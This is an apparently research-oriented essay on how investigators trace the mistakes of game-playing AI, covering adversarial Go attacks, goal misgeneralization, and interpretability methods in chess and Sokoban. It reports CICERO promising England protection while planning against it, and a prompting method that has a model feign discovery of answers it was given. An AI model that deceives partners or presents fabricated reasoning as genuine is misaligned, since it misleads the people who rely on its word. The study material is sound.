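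In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the role of convolution by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which any point can exchange information with any other in a single layer. The program played at roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move. A retrained adversary still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely alternative, since a program that only plays itself may never explore such positions.

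Self-play doesn't seem to be the whole cause either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One network was purely convolutional, and the other had transformer blocks in place of some convolutional ones. On 24 games from the original attack, the attack's probability of success was 70.44% against the first network and 23.91% against the second. The convolutional network was therefore badly vulnerable even without self-play, and the type of network mattered. The rarity of large rings in both human games and self-play fits these results better than self-play or network type alone.

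A written trace might have made this work much shorter. If KataGo had written "my outer group has 16 liberties", any Go player could have shown it was wrong by counting. Without such a sentence, the investigators needed an opponent that could reproduce the defeat at will, pairs of nearly identical positions, and newly trained networks to test their theories.

### What the defences achieved

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions with dangerous rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version using 32 visits per move. But retrained and new adversaries soon found ways to win. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of training in which an adversary and a defender took turns improving against each other. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and *Beyond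 the Board*, a summary of the later work:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More ring positions, May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
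| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained adversary in the last row won only 4% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits. But training it to win 81% of games at 512 visits took less than 5% of the defender's training compute. Its rings differed from earlier ones in ways that hardly matter to a human player. The defenders had apparently learned to handle only particular kinds of ring.

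In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently for nothing. The natural recapture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo's network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal, and the gift would not help even if the recapture were allowed. Researchers can describe this mistake exactly and reproduce it, but they have not explained why KataGo makes it.

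In March 2026 David Wu told Go Magic, a Go teaching site, that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the formerly misjudged positions correctly. He considers the research problem "still unsolved", because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover with examples. People usually grasp the idea after seeing a few examples. Later in 2026 KataGo gained its own transformer network. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, credits the network with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It may still be vulnerable to ring attacks, as Tseng and colleagues' transformer was.

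### Agents that learned the wrong goal

KataGo had the correct objective but misjudged certain positions. In earlier experiments with simple video games, agents failed differently, playing skilfully but pursuing a goal their designers had not intended.

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but ran to the end of the level and often missed the coin.

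In training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward of 10 per level, so neither the objective nor even a perfect score could show which goal the agent had learned. The researchers had to move the coin to find out, just as Wu had to break the ring.

Once the designers knew the cause, this failure was easier to fix than the one in Go because they could identify the feature that needed to vary, the coin's position. Nobody can list all the ways a ring might appear on a Go board. Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure less common. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins throughout the level.

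In a related experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line when offered both. Whether this counts as an error depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, which the reward did not specify. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the test in a simplified five-by-five maze and measured the agents' preferences separately from their ability to find their way, because even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out.

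## What can be recovered from inside a learned policy

Investigators found out why KataGo lost its rings, and why agents in CoinRun missed the coin, mostly by changing the game and watching what the policy did. They can also look inside the network. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. Unlike raw reasoning, which providers withhold in part, the activations are all available to anyone with a copy of the network, who can record and change them. Investigators still have to work out what the numbers mean.

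### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a network's output. To make one, a program blurs or otherwise alters a small part of the image, runs the network again and measures how much the action scores change. Suppose a network gives "left" a score of 2.0. If blurring the ball lowers the score to 0.5 and blurring a corner of the screen lowers it to 1.9, the map will be bright at the ball and dark in the corner. Making the map takes almost no expert labour, but a person still has to decide what the bright areas mean.

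In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims that researchers had made in 11 papers when interpreting saliency maps of game-playing policies. Forty of the claims used a map to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three of those came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver, mistaken it for an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove this, since the diver would also be bright on the map if the agent had told divers and enemies apart and shot anyway.

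They then tested three interpretations of their own by changing the games. The agents played Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man.

| What the map suggested | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at tunnels through the bricks | Move the bricks sideways, including the tunnel | The tunnel became dimmer on the map after a shift to the left and brighter after a shift to the right |
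| The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies | Move enemies closer or further away | Almost no effect on their brightness |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Reset, randomise, freeze or reverse the score | Play got worse by varying amounts, but the map hardly changed |

The last result is the most relevant to an audit. The number on the screen affected the agent's play, and the saliency map highlighted it, but only the altered games revealed the effect. The map also didn't distinguish the more harmful changes from the milder ones. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, not to confirm them. All three tests concerned general habits rather than the loss of a particular life or game.

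### Probes

Probes, which read information from a network's activations, work on both learned policies and language models. Training a probe on a chess policy requires many positions labelled with a fact, such as whether the king is in danger. A chess program can often supply the labels, so people mainly have to decide what to look for.

In 2022 McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. The concepts, such as king safety and threats, came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine. In 2025 Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, whose time is much scarcer than the labour needed to train a probe. Both projects studied what AlphaZero had learned in general, not why it played a particular bad move.

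Probes could still help explain a single defeat. Researchers could have tested David Wu's explanation of KataGo's defeats by training a probe to read the number of liberties from the activations and checking whether its count was too high for a ring of stones.

The main weakness of probes is that a network may contain information without using it, as Cruz (2025) points out in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. To show that the information affects the move, a researcher has to change the activations.

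### Changing activations in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero without its search, using only the network that assigns a probability to each move. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it holds about a given square at a given layer.

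Their main method, activation patching, resembles Nagar and Tan's replacement of activations in a tic-tac-toe model, but changes one square at a time:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the position, such as adding a pawn, so that the network no longer favours that move. Run the network on this version and save its activations.
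3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls. A large fall means that the network needed the information stored there.

In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6. A pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Patching h4 in the network's middle layers had a large effect, which would have no obvious explanation if the network judged the knight move only by how the current position looks.

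The same was true across about 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square that the player's next move would reach lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the next move's destination, the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

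The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. It is one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. A probe could predict the player's next move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

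This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions. Cruz found traces of moves up to seven plies into a line, though the seventh seems close to the limit. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers alternative lines. The mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. Jenner and colleagues had found a connection in one component, and that component mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. So an investigator can't assume that a component that explains one move will explain the next.

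The experiments took Jenner and colleagues about a day of computing, but people also had to interpret the network's components. The researchers looked through its 360 attention heads, which pass information between squares, and identified 78 that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They kept only puzzles that the network solved, because they had no reason to expect it to represent the best line in the others, so their results explain its good moves but not its mistakes.

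### A winning move that disappears in the last layers

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies these methods to mistakes. It adapts a technique called the logit lens to find which move the network would favour if it stopped at an earlier layer. The adapted technique switches off everything the later layers would add and passes the result to the part of the network that calculates move probabilities.

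The layers are numbered 0 to 14. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the one that stopped at layer 0 was rated 609, the one that stopped at layer 10 was rated 1,082, and the full network was rated 2,268. The later layers therefore usually improve the move a great deal. In some puzzles, however, an intermediate layer favoured the right move and the full network did not. The researchers collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles.

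In one of them, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force checkmate on the next move. The table shows the probability of this move and three others after selected layers:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 47.9% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
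| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The network retreats the queen to c8. Stockfish then rates Black almost five pawns behind, so the retreat turns a forced win into a probable loss.

At layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability. The network probably just favours captures at that stage, so these figures don't show that it had found the checkmate. By layer 12 it has rejected three of them. Cutting the single connection that Jenner and colleagues identified lowers the final probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%, which is direct evidence of look-ahead.

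### Testing what went wrong

The researchers tested whether the network loses the winning move because its look-ahead fails in these positions. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Probes predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

The researchers conclude that look-ahead works normally and that something else overrides it. The evidence for this is stronger for the puzzles as a group than for each one. One test used 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the winning move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the main look-ahead connection and a backup removed the move from first place in 44.4% of them, compared with 7.5% when the researchers cut other connections. They regard the 44.4% as a minimum, since the information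 may also travel by other routes. But in more than half of these puzzles, the test doesn't show that the intermediate layers needed look-ahead to prefer the winning move.

The moves themselves suggested what might be overriding it. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, while the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each layer favours safe play. For a concept c, such as the safety of one's own king, a layer's preference is

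Δc = Σ π(m)·[c(s′) − c(s)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives move m, s is the current position and s′ the position after m. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 30 points and a retreat raises it by 20. A layer that gives the sacrifice a probability of 80% has a preference of 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × 20 = −20. If a later layer gives it only 10%, the preference rises to +15. Using Stockfish 8's concepts and a large sample of ordinary positions, the researchers found that the late layers did shift from attack towards safety.

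They then tried to reverse the shift. They calculated how the activations would have to change for the network to give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. On 10,000 general puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.5%, as the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles. Pushing the activations in random directions helped much less.

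This supports the idea that a preference for safety causes many of the mistakes, but the change also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to restore. The change may work partly by making the network play more boldly, which helps in puzzles because many of the solutions are sacrifices. A similar change at layer 2 gives better evidence of an override, because in the forgotten puzzles that it solved, the intermediate layers behaved much as before and about three quarters of the improvement came from the final layer.

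The researchers also checked whether the training objective caused the mistakes. Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learns to match the results of a search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The objective would therefore have corrected the mistakes if these positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. A habit of playing safe presumably worked well in the positions that did come up.

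### How close this comes to a traced error

For the position with the queen, the evidence identifies both the stage at which the network loses the right move and a change that restores it. Reading the move at layer 13 amounts to removing the final layer, and the network then plays the winning capture, its first choice at 30.6%. Across all forgotten puzzles, 63.4% still had the winning move in first place just before the network's last processing step.

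The reason for this mistake is less certain. The researchers report how often their push against safety worked in large sets of puzzles, but not whether it restored the capture on f1. Even if it did, the network might only have become bolder. The case resembles a language model that reaches a sound conclusion in its trace and then does something else. An investigator can see where the failure happened and has a plausible explanation, but no false statement to correct.

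"Override" is also too strong for some cases. In another position, the network gave 35.99% to the winning queen capture and 36.12% to its top move.

Removing the final layer would be a poor repair, because the network would then miss 23.3% of the hard puzzles it now solves. Search is a much better one. The table shows how often Leela played the winning move in the forgotten puzzles when it could examine more positions:

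| Limit on search | Winning move played |
|---|---|
| No search beyond the current position | 0.0% |
| 8 positions | 53.7% |
| 128 positions | 92.0% |
| 2,048 positions | 99.1% |

In serious play, engines examine far more positions than this, so the fault probably explains few of the full engine's losses. The search log is a better place to start when investigating those losses. The fault matters more for a policy that plays without search.

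One researcher carried out all the experiments, using existing code and a workstation with two high-end consumer graphics cards. Most of the computing takes two to three days to repeat. Once the tools exist, showing which move each layer favours in a new position should take little time. To explain why the preference changed, someone must still propose a cause and design a test for it. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela's network, but tested the cause in only one.

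### Reading plans in Sokoban

Researchers understand the workings of a smaller network in much more detail. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The network was trained by reinforcement learning on 10-by-10 boards and plays without an external search.

Bush and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a network of this type and found that its activations contain a plan of future moves that affects what the agent does. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then showed that an investigator can read the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a certain direction. For a box at the top left and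 a target at the bottom right, the plan might look like this:

```
↓ . .
↓ . .
→ → T
```

A "down" channel is active on the two squares with down arrows, and a "right" channel on the other two. The network builds such a plan in several steps:

1. It activates a few squares next to each box and target.
2. It extends these pieces of path square by square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. It tends to continue straight ahead and turn only when it has to.
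3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the path.
4. The negative numbers spread back along a dead end and weaken it, so another route can take over.
5. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.
6. The network works out how the agent has to move to make these pushes, and other channels select the next action.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the channels remembered from earlier moves. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

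They also edited plans to make the agent take a different action:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| Box movements, using earlier probes | 82.5% |
| Agent movements, using earlier probes | 20.7% |

The 99.7% figure is the least informative because those channels come just before the output. The probes probably did worse because they also used channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which helps explain their low score.

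These channels provide something like a reasoning trace that demonstrably affects the agent's moves. An investigator can save the plan before every move and check it against the board. In one experiment, researchers changed the negative numbers at a wall to positive ones, and the network failed to abandon a dead end and planned a path through the wall. If such a path appeared in an ordinary game, an investigator could recognise it as easily as a false sentence about the board.

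The plans also showed that the network's preference differs from the training objective. The reward slightly penalises every step, which should favour short paths, but the network chooses the first path it completes with enough strength. This is usually the shorter one, because the network extends paths one square at a time. When the researchers supplied two partly drawn paths that each needed two more squares, the network chose the one of length 13 over the one of length 7.

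### A failure explained and repaired

The Sokoban study also explains why the network fails on some large levels. The network can solve some levels much larger than those it was trained on, but it fails on zigzag levels bigger than 15 by 15 and on large versions of another test level. The channels show that the plan fades as it gets longer and disappears after about 10 to 15 squares. The connections that extend a path are too weak to sustain a longer plan, because the small training boards never required stronger ones.

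In a simplified example where each extension keeps 80% of the signal, about 11% (0.8¹⁰) remains after ten squares. If the connections are 1.2 times as strong, each extension keeps 96%, and about 66% remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues made this repair by multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2, which let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 and the other level at 40 by 40. (The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40-by-40 level, but its appendix shows that this factor traps the plan in a loop.) The original output stage works only on 10-by-10 boards, so for larger ones they used a substitute that predicts the next action from the activations.

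This meets the main requirements for tracing an error better than the chess example does. Without any written reasoning, the investigators could see the fault in a particular failed level, explain it by how the network was trained, and correct it so that the agent succeeded. The fault is a general weakness, but it also explains the individual failures.

Interpreting the network took a great deal of expert work. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and couldn't interpret 21 of them. They also built on several earlier studies of the same type of network. An automatic method later found similar channels in four other networks trained separately, so some of this work may not need to be repeated for similar networks. Leela's chess network is larger, with 768 numbers per square in each of its 15 layers, or 11,520 per square in all, and chess plans are harder to draw as arrows on a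 board.

Even in Sokoban, some choices remain unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box, switches to another and then returns to the first, and the researchers don't know what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan the network chooses, in ways that don't track which plan is best. If such a choice made a level impossible to solve, the channels would show which plan the agent had followed, but not why the network chose it.

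## Agents that combine strong play with a readable record

Some researchers have tried to design agents that leave a readable record, rather than interpret a finished network as the Sokoban study did. Such a record helps explain a defeat only if the agent's move depended on it, and the designs differ widely in how much the moves depend on the record.

### A rulebook written by the agent

The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* keeps two documents in plain language, a rulebook on how the game works and a playbook of strategic advice. At the start it knows only which actions are available. Before each move, a language model assesses the position, predicts what would happen after each available action, and picks the action with the best predicted outcome. Between games, the model reviews its moves and their results and revises both documents, which become part of its input in later games.

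Wang and colleagues tested this design with Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. The agent got a reward of 1 for completing a game and 0 otherwise. Each success rate comes from 256 attempts:

| Game | Board | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 5 by 5, three mines | 54% |
| Frozen Lake (reach a goal without falling into a hole) | 6 by 6, six holes | 97% |
| Sokoban | 6 by 6, one box | 84% |

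These are small puzzles without an opponent, so the results don't show that the design would produce a strong chess player.

The agent's reasoning can be very clear. In Minesweeper, each number counts the mines in the surrounding squares, and the player has to uncover every square that has no mine. In one published example, the top right corner of the board looks like this, with dots for covered squares:

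```
1 . . .
1 1 2 1
```

A reader can check every step of the agent's reasoning. The first 1 in the lower row touches only the first dot, so the agent concludes that it is a mine. The next 1 touches the first two dots, and the first is already a mine, so the second is safe. The 2 touches all three, so the third dot is also a mine. The agent uncovers the second dot and wins.

Some of the agent's skill isn't in the documents, although Wang and colleagues call its decision-making "transparent and auditable". Reinforcement learning also adjusts the model's parameters according to the results, as it does for a learned policy. An untrained model with the correct rules in its prompt won 26% of Minesweeper games. A model trained only on Frozen Lake, which wrote its own Minesweeper documents but had no further training, won 47%. Either the documents or the earlier training could explain the difference.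 Giving the finished documents to an untrained model would help separate the two explanations.

The rulebook affects play. Without one, the agent hardly improved at Minesweeper, and with one that it wrote once and never revised, it improved briefly and then got worse. But an auditor can't assume that the agent follows every line. One line of the published rulebook requires the final board to have no covered squares and no uncovered mines, which is impossible with three mines on the board, while another line gives the correct condition. In the example above, the agent treats a board with only the mines covered as a win, so it ignored the impossible condition, unless the rulebook and the example come from different stages of training. In one of Guo and colleagues' CircleCat games, this kind of agent also wrote good advice and didn't follow it.

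Wang and colleagues also tried to train a version that output moves without reasoning. Its attempts from any one starting layout either all succeeded or all failed, so every advantage was zero and training had nothing to reinforce. Written reasoning made the attempts differ, so it influenced the moves, although false reasoning could have had the same effect.

Because the rulebook is ordinary text in the prompt, an investigator can easily correct a single rule, restore the position and see whether the agent plays differently.

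### Explanations written from the answer

Another approach starts with a program that already plays well and adds the words afterwards. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, used it to train a chess model called C1:

1. Stockfish calculates the best line of play for a Lichess puzzle.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash receives the solution, together with the puzzle's difficulty and tactical themes, and writes four to ten sentences of analysis that arrive at the winning move.
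3. Qwen3 4B learns to write such analyses without seeing the solution or the hints, from about 39,600 examples.
4. Reinforcement learning on a similar number of new puzzles rewards the model when its final move is correct.

In the second step, the prompt tells Gemini to write as if it didn't know the answer and not to mention having received it. Tang and colleagues call this "Feigned Discovery Prompting". They wanted C1 to learn how to find a move rather than justify one it already knew. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 examples, removing this instruction lowered C1's accuracy from 20.1% to 16.3%.

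The table shows how many of 900 test puzzles C1 solved before and after reinforcement learning, compared with OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025:

| Puzzles | C1 before | C1 after | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 51% | 65% | 95% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 39% | 84% |
| Advanced | 30% | 39% | 54% |
| Expert | 26% | 22% | 31% |
| All, including a set sorted by theme | 40.9% | 48.1% | 76.7% |

C1 did better than Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 40.8% of puzzles without being given the answers. C1 used 178 tokens per puzzle, compared with GPT-5's 12,193, so a person can easily read everything it writes.

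Tang and colleagues' main argument for such a model is educational. Engines recommend excellent moves that people often can't understand. A model like C1 could explain those moves at the right level for each student, annotate games and point out mistakes. For this purpose, an explanation has to be true and helpful, but it doesn't have to describe how C1 found the move.

How C1's training texts were made matters to someone investigating why it played a bad move. Stockfish searches a huge number of positions to choose a move, but Gemini was given only the resulting line and generated a plausible route to the answer, so the texts don't record how Stockfish chose. C1 writes its analysis before its move, so the analysis may influence the move, but Tang and colleagues didn't test this by deleting or changing sentences. They suspect that the training texts fail to capture the logic of harder puzzles,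 which would explain why reinforcement learning didn't help on the expert ones.

### Checking more than the final move

Ethan Tang, who trained KinGPT, a chess model that doesn't explain its moves, objects that C1's reinforcement learning doesn't check the explanations, because the reward depends only on the final move. He also cites the maze experiments with swapped traces, and warns that convincing but false analysis could mislead inexperienced players.

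KinGPT's lead over C1 supports part of this objection. KinGPT, which gives no explanations, found the right first move in 70.3% of its puzzles and C1 in 53.6%, though they were tested on different samples of the same 20 puzzle themes. C1's correct moves are therefore no evidence that its explanations are correct. The comparison doesn't show that C1 ignores its explanations. C1 also learned from far fewer puzzles than KinGPT, about 79,000.

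Tang suggests rewarding correct reasoning as well as correct moves. For example, a model could write out the position after each move in a line it is considering, and a chess program could check each position. This would remove many false statements about the board, but a true statement might still have no effect on which move the model chooses.

He also tested checking moves during play. A program rejects any move that is illegal or fails to improve the position, explains why and lets the model try again, up to ten times. RedPajama 3B, a general-purpose model, found a correct move in 1.2% of positions from checkmate puzzles with one attempt, 2.0% with ten unchecked attempts and 21.2% with ten checked attempts. The rejections reliably record why the model couldn't play certain moves, because they blocked those moves, but not why the model proposed them. The checker also relies on Stockfish,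 which solved every puzzle by itself in 0.05 seconds per move, so in chess the combination is weaker than Stockfish alone.

### Traces made only of moves

A trace is much easier to check if it contains no prose. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters whose only language is chess moves. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then to write out several possible continuations of a puzzle position before choosing a move.

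To make the training traces, a 200-million-parameter model proposed eight first moves and several continuations for each. The researchers arranged these lines as a tree and wrote them out one branch at a time, with Stockfish choosing the best line as the answer. They then used reinforcement learning on the model trained on these traces, rewarding it only if it played the entire solution correctly. Unlike a model trained on single lines of play, this one also writes down alternatives it doesn't choose.

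In one published trace, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing on f7 with the queen, where a knight on g5 protects it. The trace also includes lines in which that knight first moves away to h3. One of these lines still marks the queen's capture on f7 as checkmate, then continues with a black knight taking the queen. A chess program could automatically detect that the mark is false. The model chose the immediate checkmate, so this is another case of a good move accompanied by a false statement.

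Shen and colleagues used Stockfish to score every move in the traces. If a move ranks r-th among n legal moves, its score is

(r − 1)/(n − 1)

Moves are scored by rank from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, so the third-best of 31 moves scores 2/30, or about 0.07. During reinforcement learning, the scores improved for both the model's own moves and the replies it predicted. The model also considered the correct move more often and became better at choosing the best of the moves it had considered. After a lost game, an auditor can likewise use an engine to tell whether the model never considered the right move or considered it and chose another.

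The lines did not get longer with training, and the models still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. They rarely solved puzzles rated above 2400.

Whether the trace determines the move is a separate question, but the researchers' method offers a way to answer it. They estimated the probability of move a in position s by sampling 128 traces and averaging:

π(a | s) ≈ (1/128) · Σₖ π(a | s, rₖ)

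where rₖ is the k-th trace. Suppose the average for a move is 0.5. If the move has a probability of 0.9 after half the traces and 0.1 after the other half, the choice depends heavily on the trace. If the probability is 0.5 after every trace, the trace makes no difference. The variation between traces would therefore measure their influence, while the average conceals it.

The trace is precise, but it contains no reasons. If the model leaves out the opponent's best reply, an auditor can see the gap but not whether the model misread the board, forgot a rule or thought the reply was harmless. An impossible move is more informative, because it suggests a misread board. The trace also doesn't give a value for each line. It resembles a search tree but lacks the visit counts that make a search log a reliable record of how the program chose.

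### A language model as teacher

A language model can also help train a policy that produces no reasoning trace, and then take no part in the game. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams. One of the competition's games was Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields. The player with more troops on a battlefield wins it, and the player who wins more battlefields wins the round.

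Govind Arun and Sadhvik Bathini trained a network with 6.8 million parameters, roughly a thousandth the size of many competing language models. Two language models proposed moves, and the developers simulated four continuations of each to see which worked better. They used about 2,300 of these comparisons to train a teacher model, which then chose moves for 2,000 positions. They trained the small network to imitate those choices, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

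| Training | Games won | More than 60% of troops on one battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 58.4% | 14.2% |
| With imitation of the teacher | 67.9% | 8.8% |
| Full training | 78.4% | Not reported |

Putting so many troops on one battlefield is usually a mistake. A player with 20 troops who sends 14, 3 and 3 loses two of the three battlefields to an opponent who sends 6, 7 and 7. The teacher's example seems to have made this mistake less common.

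The 78.4% comes from 1,000 games. Its reported 95% interval, 77.4% to 79.4%, is too narrow, since 1,000 independent games would give about 76% to 81%. The network did less well against language models, winning 55.6% of games after imitating the teacher, up from 46.2%.

This design produces strong play for the network's size but no readable record of its decisions. The closest substitute is the training data, which contains the teacher's choices. If the network loses by overloading one battlefield, the developers can check whether the teacher made the same mistake in similar positions. If it did, the teacher is a likely source. But later reinforcement learning may also have changed the network's play, and its six built-in strategies have no names.

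Language models are also imperfect teachers of this game. In *Not Yet* (2026), people outperformed language models in a nine-battlefield Colonel Blotto tournament, and the models' choices clustered around conspicuous numbers. Simulating each proposal, as Arun and Bathini did, should filter out some of these habits.

### Messages written from a plan

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's CICERO, announced in 2022, combined a planner with a language model to play it. The planner predicted what the other players would do and chose CICERO's moves. The language model then wrote messages based on the moves planned for CICERO and the recipient. Over 40 games in an online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human average.

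CICERO therefore wrote its messages from a plan it had already made. This makes the messages easy to compare with the moves, but their purpose was to persuade other players, not to explain CICERO's decisions. A message could also match the plan when CICERO sent it but become false later, because the planner revised its choices as negotiations continued.

Later studies found that CICERO's messages matched its moves less closely than its design suggests. In *AI Deception*, a survey from 2023, Peter Park and colleagues describe a game in which CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then promised England protection there. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen games between CICERO and people. They found that CICERO consistently outplayed people but had limited ability to deceive or persuade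 them, so its success came mainly from its strategy. To explain one of its losses, an investigator should start with the planner's predictions, which determined the moves, and treat the messages as part of its play.

DeceptionNet, an entry in the *MINDGAMES* competition, had a similar structure but more readable internal quantities. It played Secret Mafia, in which a few players have hidden hostile roles and everyone votes on whom to eliminate. One network estimated each player's role and scored each player for suspicion and trust. Another used these estimates, among other information, to choose a vote or a type of remark, such as an accusation. A template then turned the remark into a sentence. If the agent voted against an ally, an investigator could check whether it had given that player a high suspicion score, then lower the score and see whether the vote changed. DeceptionNet did not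 finish in the top three in either division.

### Tactics as logical rules

Rules written in formal logic can serve both as a readable record and as the means of choosing a move. Krishnan and Martens took seven chess patterns that PAL, a program from 1992, had learned from examples, and turned each into a rule that suggests moves. The rule for a pin, for instance, suggests moving a bishop, rook or queen to attack an enemy piece that stands in front of the enemy king, so that the piece can't move away.

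When this rule chooses a move, it faithfully explains the choice because it caused it. Its faults are also easy to find. For example, the published rule doesn't require the attacking piece to be safe, so it can suggest pinning a knight with a bishop on a square where a pawn can capture the bishop. A programmer can add the missing condition and know exactly which suggestions will change.

Krishnan and Martens tested the rules on 325,830 positions from human games. A rule's coverage is the share of positions in which it applies. Its divergence measures how much worse its suggestions are than an engine's best move. For each position, the errors of up to three suggestions m₁, m₂ and m₃ are combined as

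Σᵢ Error(mᵢ) / log₂(1 + i)

and the divergence is the average over the positions where the rule applies. The researchers used two engines: Stockfish, and a version of Maia, a network trained to play like people, at about beginner level.

| Rule | Coverage | Divergence, Stockfish | Divergence, Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten a piece | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
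| Check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
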